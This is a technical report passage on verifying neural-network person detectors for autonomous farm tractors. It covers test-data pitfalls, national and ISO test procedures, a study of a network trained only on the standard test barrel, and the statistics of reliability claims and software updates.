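Even extensive recording of ordinary work captures few examples of rare encounters. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a child lying down, 10,000 recorded encounters will contain about ten such cases. The manufacturer has to stage these cases and include them in the data far more often than they occur naturally.

The average miss rate depends on the mix of postures in the test. Suppose half the people in a staged test are lying down, and the detector misses 11% of them but only 1% of those standing. The average miss rate is 6%. If only one person in 100 lies down in real fields, the average there is 1.1%, even though the detector still misses 11% of people lying down. Checking a separate limit for each group therefore requires results for that group alone.

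NREC's experience suggests that training data also affects how well a detector finds people in unusual postures. About one in 17 of its orange-grove images showed an unusual posture, compared with one in six from the apple orchard. On unusual postures, the detector trained on orange-grove images scored 13.0 and the one trained on apple-orchard images scored 37.6, although their overall scores were almost equal. Part of the gap probably arose because most of the unusual postures in the test also came from the apple orchard. Even so, detectors with similar overall scores can differ greatly in how well they detect people in unusual postures.

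People behind foliage are another problem, because annotators may miss them too. NREC's main score excludes people who are more than 70% hidden, on the grounds that a human often can't identify them without the neighbouring images. This exclusion is fair when comparing detectors, but an orchard machine regularly pushes through branches, and a person behind them may be within its reach.

If an annotator overlooks someone in the test data, the test won't count a miss when the detector overlooks them too, and will wrongly count a false alarm when the detector finds them. The tractor's detector is allowed to miss only one person in 20,000, so if annotators overlook one in 1,000, there could be 20 times as many labelling errors as permitted misses. A second annotator would help, but the two are likely to overlook the same well-hidden people. Staged encounters avoid much of this problem, because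 the team knows where it put everyone and can check the labels against a written plan.

Annotators also need a consistent rule for partly hidden people. NREC drew boxes around only the visible part, because annotators would have to guess at the rest. Hawkins required boxes around the whole stop sign, where the hidden part is easy to infer. If a dataset mixes the two rules, a detector that correctly boxes the visible 40% of a kneeling picker may be marked wrong because its box overlaps too little with the label.

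### Leakage between training and test fields

A test measures how a detector handles new situations only if the test data is separate from the training data. Leakage occurs when the same people, places or images appear in both, and it makes the detector seem more accurate than it is.

Wan and colleagues' test set probably contains versions of photographs that are also in their training set. They expanded their 406 photographs to 1,624 images by changing the exposure, adding blur or noise, or flipping the picture, and then divided the images into training, validation and test sets. If they divided the images at random, about 97% of the test images have a version of the same photograph in the training set. The network could have recognised a particular ditch or parked truck instead of learning what such things look like in general. They should have divided the original photographs before making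 altered copies.

Video frames leak between training and test sets in the same way, because a random split puts one frame in training and the next in the test. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026), which is about finding fruit, avoided this by grouping images by collection date and never splitting a group between the sets. NREC kept all sequences of the same person in the same outfit together. But its apple orchard was so small that the truck drove through the same rows several times, so some test images probably show trees that also appear in the training images.

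How strictly a manufacturer must separate training and test data depends on what it wants to claim. To claim that the detector works on farms it has never seen, the manufacturer has to keep whole farms, and everyone filmed there, out of the training data. The University of Lincoln's robotics group, LCAS, is building tests of this kind. Its *Agri-Human Dataset Benchmark* includes tests of detectors on a different set of images from the one they were trained on, and measures how much results change between ordinary and fisheye cameras.

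### Blur and haze

Developers can extend a test set by degrading its images with software. In *DeepCert* (2021), haze is a blend of the original picture and a single colour, with a setting ε between 0 and 1:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

Haze blends each pixel with a single colour, in a proportion ε. At ε = 0 the picture is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a solid colour. Suppose a dark jacket has a brightness of 60 and the soil behind it 100. With white haze (255) and ε = 0.5, these become 157.5 and 177.5, so the difference between them falls from 40 to 20. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which imitates a lens that is greasy or out of focus.

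The same haze setting represents different weather at different distances, because uniform fog reduces contrast by the same fraction with every metre. A setting of 0.5 removes half the contrast. If that loss occurs over 10 m, about 5% of the contrast remains at 43 m, which is the visibility under a common definition. If it occurs over 80 m, the distance at which Hawkins's network had to detect stop signs, visibility is about 350 m. The setting therefore represents dense fog for a person 10 m from the tractor, but only light fog for a road sign 80 m away. In the dense fog, a person 35 m away keeps only 9% of their contrast, which makes the detection distance required on a wet slope unrealistic.

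In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018), the NREC group of Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues used distances from stereo images to simulate haze and poor focus more realistically, and tested several person detectors. In some cases, performance collapsed after changes that a human could barely see. The blog post announcing the paper, also titled *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018), shows the images on which moderate blur and haze affected MS-CNN most. To keep detecting the person in these images, the user would have had to accept between 1,000 and 100,000 times as many false alarms.

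For a camera that takes ten images a second, a 100,000-fold increase in false alarms could turn one every three hours into about ten a second. No farmer would accept that, so the threshold would stay where it was and the detector would miss the person. These were the worst examples, and the detectors are now old, but the results are still a good reason to test each new network at several strengths of blur and haze, and to check the results for individual people as well as the average.

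Degrading the test images doesn't add people to the test, so 1,000 encounters shown at five levels of haze are still 1,000 encounters. Real dust is also uneven. It billows up behind a cultivator and may cover someone's legs while leaving their head clear. Wan and colleagues simulated dust and mist by adding random noise to at most 1% of the image, which probably looks more like the output of a poor camera than a dusty field.

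### When synthetic images count as evidence

With simulation or generative AI, developers can create whole scenes, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a toddler lying in front of a tractor in dust at sunset. Computer-rendered scenes also come with exact labels. People have to interpret and label real images, which Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, say is so expensive that test sets tend to be small. They also warn that differences between simulation and reality make results from simulated worlds less valid.

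Those differences matter less in training than in testing. The developer can keep odd-looking synthetic toddlers in the training data if they help the network find real ones, and can check whether they do by testing it on real images. If the test images are synthetic, the manufacturer has to show that the detector fails on them in the same circumstances as it does in the field.

A developer could test a simulator by staging 200 real encounters with adults and mannequins, then recreating each one in the simulator with the same position, posture, light and dust. If the detector misses ten people in each set, the miss rates match at 5%. But if only one of the misses occurs in the same encounter in both sets, the simulator failed to predict nine of the ten real misses, and a developer relying on it would work on the wrong conditions. The developer therefore has to compare the results encounter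 by encounter. Even then, agreement supports the simulator only in conditions similar to those tested, so agreement in dust over dry clay doesn't establish that the simulator's fog is realistic.

The developer also shouldn't train and test on images from the same simulator, because the network may learn to recognise people by the way that simulator renders them. This is another form of leakage, and keeping the training and test scenes separate doesn't prevent it.

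A simulated miss is useful even before any of this work is done, because the team can recreate the scene in a field and check whether the detector misses the person there too. Simulated successes are much weaker evidence, so even if the detector finds all of 10,000 simulated toddlers, the manufacturer should report that result separately and not add it to the count of real encounters.

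## Testing the detector on a machine with dummies and test objects

Tests on images check the network's output but not the horn, the brakes or the implement. To check the whole obstacle protective system, testers put something in the machine's way and see whether the machine stops. Using a person is usually too dangerous, so they use a plastic obstacle or a dummy. The result is useful only if the detector would respond to a person in the same way.

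### What ISO 18497-4 requires

The fourth part of ISO 18497 deals with verification, which means checking that each protective measure works as designed, and validation, which means judging whether those checks and the resulting protection are adequate. ISO (2024) requires anyone who follows the obstacle-protection part to use these verification methods as well. ISO lists five, shown here with examples for the invented tractor:

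| Method | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Looking and listening, without special equipment | Checking that the horn sounds |
| Measurement | Comparing physical values with limits | Measuring the stopping distance |
| Test | Running the machine or its parts in normal and abnormal conditions | Driving at a dummy |
| Simulation | Evaluating the machine virtually | Running the detector on computer-made fog scenes |
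| Analysis | Evaluating the other results together with the design | Tracing which combinations of failures could leave a person undetected |

The standard also sets the minimum methods for checking each requirement. In the final draft of April 2024, ISO required both a test and a simulation for preventing missed, late, misclassified and wrongly located detections, so field tests alone are not enough. Measurement isn't part of the minimum, so a manufacturer could record that the tractor stopped without recording how far away it first detected the obstacle. That distance would show whether it stopped with metres to spare or only just in time.

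Validation requires someone to evaluate whether the tests and simulations were appropriate, whether the risk fell as intended, whether the control system reached its performance level, and whether the user information is complete. The clause doesn't require that person to be independent.

The clause also does not set a pass rate or a number of trials. A manufacturer could drive at one obstacle once, judge that this was appropriate, and argue that it had followed the clause. An annex to the document gives about 25 pages of example test procedures, but it is informative, so a manufacturer can ignore any figures in it.

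ISO notes that type-C standards may give more detailed methods. One for autonomous soil-working machines, which would suit the invented tractor, only reached its first ballot as a proposed project in February 2026. ISO says the proposed scope excludes "partially or fully self-evolving behavior", so whether the standard would apply to a frozen network may again depend on what that phrase means.

Three further informative annexes help testers design their own procedures. One gives values for human movement and refers to sources of body measurements for adults and children. Another lists environmental influences such as fog, dust and icing. The third describes a test obstacle that can represent a seated person, a small person or an animal. It is a matt plastic barrel with a narrower "head", coloured olive green to make it hard to see in a field. Testers can fill it with water to imitate the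 composition of a body, and warm the water for thermal cameras.

### Japan's tractor test

Japan's National Agriculture and Food Research Organization (NARO) began inspecting driverless farm machinery in 2018. *Risk Analysis, Safety Assurance Requirements, and Safety Evaluation Test* (Konya and Kikuchi, 2024) describes NARO's criteria as minimum requirements. The criteria apply only to machines that a user supervises from in or near the field.

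NARO's *Autonomous Agri-machinery Test (tractors)* (2021) uses the ISO obstacle on a flat, paved surface. The tester places it in front of the tractor in three positions: on the centre line and in line with each outer edge of the tractor and its implement. The tractor then drives towards it in autonomous mode at the maximum permitted speed. It must give a warning when the obstacle enters the warning zone. When the obstacle enters the hazard zone, the tractor and implement must stop without touching it. The tester repeats the test in reverse with the obstacle behind the tractor.

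The outer positions are useful because a detector that watches only the tractor's own path would fail with a wide implement. But the procedure doesn't specify the weather or the number of runs, the obstacle stands still, and pavement gives tyres better grip than soil. At 15 km/h on dry, level ground, the invented tractor could avoid the barrel even if it first reacted 7 m away, but it needs 9.7 m for a person walking towards it, and 35 m on a wet slope. The manufacturer has to show by other means that the detector works at those distances.

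In an optional start-up test, the tester puts the obstacle in the hazard zone of the parked tractor and gives the start command, and the tractor must not move. This test should be compulsory, because a farmer who starts the job by phone is usually standing near the machine.

### Fog, field edges and a child dummy in France

The French research institute INRAE worked with robot manufacturers on four protocols called Agricultural Robot Performance Assessment (ARPA). In *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025) compare these protocols with the Japanese test.

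ARPA 1 resembles NARO's test. The robot approaches the standard obstacle in an undisturbed environment, first with the obstacle directly ahead and then with it to the side. The robot must give an alarm when the obstacle enters the warning zone and stop before hitting it.

ARPA 2 adds fog and rain. The robot stands still in a chamber that produces and monitors the weather, and the tester places the obstacle ahead of it at the edge of the hazard zone, then at the edge of the warning zone. Before each series, the tester runs the same weather without an obstacle, because a sensor that mistakes fog for an obstacle would otherwise seem to work perfectly. But a stationary robot doesn't throw up spray or shake its cameras, so the test doesn't measure how well it would detect the obstacle while driving through a wet field.

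ARPA 3 tests whether the robot stays in its work area. The test field has an irregular outline, roughly like a whale, with sharp and blunt corners. Its size depends on the robot's dimensions, and its edge can be a physical or virtual barrier. In two of the three test modes, the robot follows set paths, and in the third the tester gives it a path that crosses the boundary. Staying inside the work area protects people outside the field, whom the detector may not pick up until the machine has left it. Konya and Kikuchi report that people walking on farm roads beside the field were a risk in Japanese trials of robot tractors, rice transplanters and combines.

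ARPA 4 tests human detection with a heated child dummy made to a car-testing standard. The dummy is placed standing, lying along the robot's path, or lying across it, in a field or between orchard rows. The robot must stop before any part of the machine, including the implement, touches the dummy. From a low camera, someone lying along the path appears as a small shape with feet or a head in front, while someone lying across it shows their full length.

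Piovaccari and colleagues point out that NARO's tractor test treats people and obstacles as one detection problem, while the French protocols test them separately. The French approach suits a neural network better, because the network may use quite different learned features to detect a green barrel and a child.

### Britain's test with a stationary robot

ARRNet's British procedure keeps the robot still so that real people can be used in the test. The robot must first pass a test on recorded images. For that earlier test, ARRNet's *HRI Off-line Detection and Tracking Test Procedure* (2025) also includes an optional tracking check, which counts how often the software mistakenly gives a person a new identity.

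For the live test, ARRNet specifies a straight path 10 to 20 m long, for example in a strawberry polytunnel. The robot can stay parked with its autonomous mode on while people, dummies, trolleys or cardboard boxes stand in its field of view or move across it. The people are adults in light, dark or high-visibility clothing. Some carry a tray or box, and some may be partly hidden. The robot signals each detection with a light or sound, and an observer records the result. The testers then vary the distance, angle, lighting and type of target.

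The score is the number of successful detections divided by the number of trials, so a robot that signals in 57 of 60 trials scores 95%. There is no pass mark. The observer notes false detections, but the score doesn't include them, so a robot whose buzzer sounded constantly would score 100%. A few runs with nobody in view, like the blank run in ARPA 2, would solve this.

The specified conditions are mild, with firm, dry ground, temperatures of 10 to 30 °C and light of 100 to 1,000 lux. An overcast day is often brighter than that, and direct sun can reach 100,000 lux, so the test leaves out the glare that makes people hard to see. ARRNet took the lighting range from the 2019 edition of ISO 18646-2, a standard for measuring how well service robots navigate. The current edition (ISO, 2024) covers indoor environments, with an annex on outdoor use, and states that it doesn't apply to verifying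 safety requirements. The test also has no child dummy and no kneeling or lying dummies.

A robot that does well can go on to a moving test. In ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure* (2025), the robot approaches an obstacle at its normal speed. It must detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials, act within 0.5 seconds of detecting it, keep at least 300 mm away, and have no collisions. On a straight approach a missed obstacle normally means a collision, so the last criterion is much stricter than the first. The 95% criterion alone would allow 1,000 times as many misses as the invented tractor's limit of one in 20,000. The reaction time is measured from detection, so late recognition shows up only in the clearance.

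COVR's *Test Mobile Platform to Maintain a Separation Distance*, a protocol for small farm robots, also checks that the gap between the robot and a stationary dummy exceeds a predefined value after the robot has come to a full stop.

### The OECD's draft

A manufacturer that sells in several countries would prefer to pass one test that all of them accept. The OECD has run such a system for ordinary tractors since 1959, in which countries use standard tests and agree to recognise each other's results. Its sub-working group on autonomous machines builds on the work in France and elsewhere. INRAE's *Study of standards and procedures* describes the aim as basic rules and protocols that all member countries can follow.

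OECD's *Tractor Codes Sub-Working Groups* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the group still had a mandate to "explore the feasibility" of a common test code and was refining its scope. By April 2026 its mandate was to draft one, according to *Agricultural Robots with Safety Issues* (Silleli, 2026), by the group's chair, Hasan Silleli of Ankara University. He presented a draft that includes a test of the virtual field boundary, in a field large enough for at least ten turns, and a test of detection when the machine starts. The detection test closely resembles NARO's optional test. The OECD's tests will be voluntary.

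The procedures compare as follows:

| Procedure | Target | Machine's motion | Weather | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARO tractor test | Standard obstacle | Maximum permitted speed, forwards and in reverse | Not specified | Warns, then stops without contact |
| ARPA 1 | Standard obstacle | Driving | Undisturbed | Warns, then stops without contact |
| ARPA 2 | Standard obstacle | Stationary | Artificial fog and rain | Detects the obstacle |
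| ARPA 3 | Edge of the work area | Driving | Not specified | Stays inside |
| ARPA 4 | Heated child dummy | Driving | Field conditions | Stops without contact |
| ARRNet detection test | Adults, dummies, trolleys, boxes | Stationary | Dry and mild | None |
| ARRNet stopping test | Obstacle | Normal speed | The same in each trial | 95% detected, 300 mm clearance, no collisions |
| OECD draft, on starting | Test obstacle | Parked, with a start command | Not specified | Does not move |

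None of them appears to combine a human-shaped target with a moving machine in fog or rain, and none appears to include dust. A chamber long enough for the hypothetical tractor to brake in would probably be expensive. An outdoor stand that moved a dummy past the sensors day and night for a year would cost less and include real weather, but it wouldn't test the brakes.

Published results are much harder to find than procedures. Piovaccari and colleagues report no measurements, and pass and fail counts for commercial machines seem rare. The most informative published result for the standard obstacle comes from a network built to show what was wrong with the test.

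### The network that recognised only the barrel

In 2015 the draft of ISO 18497 required machines to detect the barrel 99.99% of the time. In *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines* (2016), Steen, Christiansen and colleagues set out to meet this requirement with a detector that would be useless for protecting people.

They started with AlexNet, a network already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and replaced its last layer with one that had two outputs, barrel and no barrel. They then fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on new images. These came mainly from 437 frames of five short iPhone videos of the barrel. The team cut the frames into smaller pieces with and without the barrel and added other images without it. Training took one to two hours.

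The test recordings came from a sensor kit on a mower driving towards barrels, people and animals in row crops and grass. Everything it approached stood still. The network found the barrel on every approach:

| | Row crops | Grass mowing |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches in which it found the barrel | 14 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Distance at first detection | 10 to 20 m, 14.6 m on average | About 6 m |
| Share of labelled barrels found, frame by frame | 36.7% | 28.1% |
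| Share of detections that were barrels | 99.9% | 90.8% |

The detector did not respond to adults or children, even when they were in the same picture as the barrel, because the team hadn't trained it to find people.

The 99.9% in the last row is the network's precision, the share of its reports that were correct. In row crops, only one of its 2,852 reports was wrong. Precision doesn't count the barrels that the network overlooked, so a detector that made a single correct report all day would score 100%. Steen and colleagues nevertheless treated precision as the success rate, partly because the draft didn't explain how to measure success. The low frame-by-frame figures are also misleading, because many of the overlooked barrels were still too far away for the network to recognise. The approaches are the best measure here, although 22 are too few to establish a rate of 99.99%.

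Detection was harder in grass because the grass hid much of the barrel, a situation the draft described only briefly. Most false detections there were of the tractor itself, and these would be easy to filter out because the tractor is always in the same part of the picture. The short detection range is a bigger problem. The hypothetical tractor needs slightly more than 6 m to stop from 15 km/h, so it would probably have hit the barrel.

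The team called its results preliminary. It hadn't covered different kinds of weather, and the software didn't run in real time. But one such network is enough for the argument, because a detector that can't detect people shouldn't be able to pass a test of person detection. The study doesn't show that any manufacturer has trained a product this way.

The 2024 edition still describes the barrel, now in an informative annex that also refers to the car industry's test dummies. The verification requirements do not include the 99.99% figure.

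### Why the barrel suits a laser scanner

A lidar responds to the shape, distance and reflectivity of whatever its pulses hit. If the lidar reliably gets an echo from a matt plastic barrel the size of a seated person, it will probably get one from a seated person in similarly dull clothing. Engineers can check these properties of the barrel and explain why the result should carry over to a person. The same reasoning applies to an ultrasonic sensor.

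A trained network responds to whatever features helped it tell its training images apart. For the barrel network, these could have been the smooth plastic, the colour or the outline, and no person has that combination. The network's ability to detect the barrel therefore gave no reason to expect that it would detect people.

A good person detector can also fail the test by correctly classifying a green barrel as not a person. The manufacturer could then add a few hundred pictures of barrels to the training data and pass. This might not make the detector worse at finding people, but the pass would no longer be evidence that it can find them.

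The barrel is still useful for testing a machine that stops for anything it doesn't recognise as safe to drive over. If the developers kept barrels out of the training data, the barrel is a fair example of an unfamiliar object, and detecting it is some evidence that the machine will stop for others. An assessor should ask whether the test object appears in the training data. A network like the one Steen and colleagues trained would be good for searching millions of images for the object.

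### Better targets

Steen and colleagues proposed replacing the barrel with lifelike dummies that stand, sit and lie, with the same colour, material and temperature as the barrel. NARO has since adopted a human-shaped target from car brake testing for its new inspection of robot combines, so that it could test machines whose AI cameras distinguish people from other things (*ロボットコンバインの安全性に関する検査の主要な実施方法と基準*, 2025). Another model is the ISO (2017) standard for earth-moving machinery, which has separate test annexes for different kinds of sensor, including one for vision systems that recognise shapes.

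A human-shaped dummy is a clear improvement on the barrel, because a network that recognises people should usually recognise the dummy too. But if every inspection uses the same dummy, developers can train on it, as they could on the barrel. The network may learn its stiff arms or plain face and still miss a person bending over a hose. Varying the dummy's clothes, size and posture makes it harder to train for the test, and the conditions table for the invented tractor shows which combinations to try.

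Testers can go further by keeping the targets secret. The manufacturer would know the rules, for example that a dummy may be any size from a toddler upwards and in any posture, but not which dummies the testers will use. However, the OECD wants repeatable and reproducible tests, and a manufacturer may complain that a competitor faced easier dummies. The test centre could make results more comparable by drawing the same number of dummies at random from each size and posture. The machine's cameras also photograph each dummy, so the manufacturer could train on those images before the next attempt. The test centre would therefore need a large stock of dummies and would have to replace it regularly.

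The best way to check whether a dummy is realistic is to compare it with a real person. With the tractor parked and its engine off, a volunteer can crouch in the stubble, and then a dummy in the same clothes can take the same place. If the detector finds the dummy in all 50 such pairs of trials but the person in only 46, the dummy is too easy to detect, and moving tests with it will make the tractor look safer than it is. If the results are reversed, moving tests will probably make the tractor look less safe than it is. Children can take part in the parked test with their parents' consent, but never in a test with a moving tractor.

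Testers can also use adult volunteers around a moving tractor if a driver controls it and passes them at a safe distance, say 5 m to the side. The detector runs without control of the brakes, and the testers shift its hazard zone 5 m sideways in software so that it treats the volunteers as being in the tractor's path. The testers can then calculate whether the detector would have requested a stop in time. The volunteers appear nearer the edge of the picture than someone directly ahead would, so the testers still need some runs with a dummy in the middle of the path.

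## How much testing a safety claim needs, and what an update does to it

A tractor that stops for a dummy in 20 tests out of 20 could still miss one person in seven. Suppose its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. The tractor gets through one encounter without a miss with probability 1 − p, and through n encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 14%, it passes all 20 tests about one time in 20:

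0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Worse detectors pass even less often, so statisticians call 14% the 95% upper limit. If the true rate were higher than 14%, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one miss. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 14%. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 0.05 when pn is about 3.

The same calculation applies to results from earlier sections. The barrel network detected the barrel on all 22 approaches, but its miss rate could still be as high as 13%, even for barrels. Monarch's 1,300 hours without an accident included perhaps 13 encounters, so the miss rate there could be as high as 21%.

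The hypothetical tractor may miss at most one person in 10,000, so its manufacturer needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. If a tractor encounters a person once per 100 hours, that takes three million machine hours, or six years for a fleet of 1,000 tractors. If the detector may account for only half of the allowed misses, the required encounters and machine hours double.

A good detector can also fail such a test through bad luck. One that misses a person in 20,000, half the permitted rate, gets through 30,000 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. The manufacturer can plan a longer test that tolerates a few misses:

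| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Years for 1,000 tractors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 6 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 15.5 |

The manufacturer has to choose the row before testing starts. If it begins with the first row and moves down one each time the detector misses somebody, it gets several chances to pass, and an inadequate detector will pass more than 5% of the time.

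### Correlated trials and small groups

A camera that records ten frames a second takes 30,000 images in 50 minutes, but neighbouring frames are so alike that those images are not 30,000 independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that allows for this. It has two parameters: x is the probability of failure in any one trial, and λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure. The chance of n trials without a failure is

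(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x ÷ (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. Suppose the tractor's network misses people in one frame out of 10,000, and that after a missed frame it misses the next one 99% of the time. Misses then come in runs of about 100 frames, so 30,000 frames are worth only about 300 independent trials. The chance of 30,000 frames without a miss rises from 5% with independent frames to 97%, so a network that would usually fail the test almost always passes it.

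Counting each encounter once removes most, but not all, of this problem. If one volunteer walks in front of the tractor 200 times in an afternoon, all 200 encounters have the same jacket, field and weather. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao note that a sudden change in driving conditions can cause an autonomous vehicle to make a series of mistakes. They also found that a record with no failures sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with some. This can happen because a few scattered failures suggest that failures don't cluster, while a perfect record may only mean that the test never reached the conditions in which they do.

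Rare cases also need their own counts. If one encounter in 1,000 involved a child lying down, 30,000 encounters would include only 30 such cases. With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would be one in 10,000 overall but nearly 10% for those children. Reducing their limit to 1% would take 300 encounters with children (or child dummies) lying down, again with no misses. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-related machine learning, gives each situation its own failure probability instead of using one overall rate.

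Testing many groups separately raises the chance that the detector passes in at least one of them by luck. If its true miss rate is exactly at the limit in each of 20 groups, and each group is tested at 95% confidence, that chance is 64%. An assessor who wants to be 95% sure about all the groups together needs a stricter test for each.

### The limits of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before carmakers did. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Extrapolating from the improvement after each bug fix didn't make the testing practical either. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove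 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

The tractor's target of one contact per million hours is much less demanding. It falls within what Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability, between one failure per 1,000 hours and one per ten million. They also identified an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. In their example, a system with ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing, but one with a single input a day needs 1.3 years. Although they doubted that real-time systems would benefit, a person detector partly does if testers count encounters instead of frames, because a team can stage in five minutes an encounter that a tractor has once in 100 hours.

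Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that an observer with no other information should give a system that has run without failure an even chance of running for the same time again. By this rule, Monarch's 1,300 hours without an accident gave even odds of another 1,300. To expect a million hours without failure, an observer must either watch the system run that long without failing or have strong reasons for confidence before the test.

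*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the best-known figures for cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. The same precision for the tractor would take 96 misses and therefore 960,000 encounters, or 192 years of the fleet's work.

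Larger fleets shorten these times. In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, one participant calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow a vehicle into mass use, which has already been decided by the time 100,000 are on the road. The tractor manufacturer has the same difficulty, because its six years of fleet data would record people walking in front of machines it had already sold.

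### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before testing starts, the developers have analysed the design, run simulations and perhaps built similar detectors. Bayesian statistics can combine the confidence gained from this work with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible miss rate, which few assessors could justify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced an approach now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution of miss rates that fits them.

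Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give a formula that works for the tractor too. Suppose its developers aimed for one miss in 100,000 encounters, and an assessor is 90% confident that they achieved it. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000. The least favourable case puts the 90% exactly at the goal. It puts the other 10% just above the limit, because among inadequate detectors those are the most likely to pass. After 8,300 encounters without a miss:

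- A detector at the goal would have passed with probability 0.99999⁸³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92.
- A detector just above the limit would have passed with probability 0.9999⁸³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.436.
- The assessor's confidence is therefore 0.9 × 0.92 ÷ (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.436) ≈ 0.95.

The result depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|
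| 90% | 8,300 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths. The required mileage fell from 275 million to 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, but rose to 476 million with 10% confidence.

The 90% is hard to justify for a neural network. Zhao and colleagues would base it partly on a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional means, but the tractor has no such system behind its detector. A good track record could help. Under a rule from Littlewood and Strigini, a method that has succeeded n times out of n has an expected success rate of (n + 1)/(n + 2), so three successful detectors would justify 80%. But confirming that even one earlier detector had reached one miss in 100,000 encounters would take 300,000 encounters without a miss. A realistic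 figure for a camera-only tractor is probably well below 80%, and the conservative method then saves little or no testing. The method still requires the manufacturer to state the figure, so an assessor can dispute it.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that farm vehicles in restricted areas could have less strict targets. In their example, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to support a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles. At 10 km/h, that limit allows one failure about every 160 hours of tillage, which would be acceptable only if "failure" meant something much milder than hitting a person.

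### Ways to need less testing

Staging encounters saves the most time. A manufacturer that stages one every five minutes for eight hours a day can complete 30,000 in 313 working days, instead of running machines for three million hours. Staging adds the assumption that the detector responds to staged people and dummies as it does to people who wander into a field. The staged mix of postures, clothing and weather also has to match the natural one, or the manufacturer has to know the natural mix well enough to correct for the difference.

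Simulation is faster still, and a developer could run a million encounters in a weekend. Counting them as test encounters assumes that the simulator reproduces every kind of miss that matters. Suppose one real encounter in 5,000 involves something the simulator renders wrongly or omits, such as a person under a flapping tarpaulin, and the detector misses all of these people. The true miss rate is then at least twice the limit of one in 10,000, even if the simulated rate is zero. Only real encounters can rule this out, and doing so at that limit takes about 30,000 of them. Simulation results are therefore better used to set the prior confidence in a Bayesian calculation than to add to the count of encounters.

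Importance sampling means testing hard cases more often than they occur and then weighting the results by their natural frequency. Say that people lying down in dust make up one natural encounter in 1,000 but half of a staged test of 2,000. If the detector misses 20 of those 1,000 people, its miss rate for them is 2%, and they add 0.001 × 0.02, or one in 50,000, to the overall miss rate. Natural operation would take a million encounters to produce those 20 misses. However, the estimate depends on the assumed frequency. If one person in 100 actually lies down in dust, the contribution is one in 5,000, which is twice the whole allowance.

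The easy cases also limit what importance sampling can achieve. Even if the detector misses no one in the other 1,000 staged encounters, the upper limit on its miss rate in ordinary encounters is still three in 1,000, or 30 times the target. The method therefore assumes that the engineers already know where nearly all the misses are, which makes it good for measuring a known weakness but poor for showing that there are no others.

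Pooling fleets helps only if the machines are alike. Ten manufacturers with 1,000 tractors each would together have 50,000 encounters a year, but the results would come from ten different networks. The manufacturers could usefully share encounter rates and lists of triggering conditions, but one company's clean record is weak evidence about another's network.

Even with identical machines, evidence from one setting counts for less in another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, the assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous, yet 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving helped less and less. Evidence would count for even less if a tractor moved from open wheat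 to an orchard, since nobody could claim that the orchard was no more dangerous.

### What survives an update

All of these calculations assume that the detector stays the same. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Developers may not want to leave a neural network unchanged through six years of testing, especially if they have learned how to improve it.

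Retraining a network can make it fail on cases it used to get right, even when its average accuracy improves. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the test photographs, but their results differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences were for the worse, replacing the first network with the second would introduce new errors, called negative flips, on 5.2% of the photographs.

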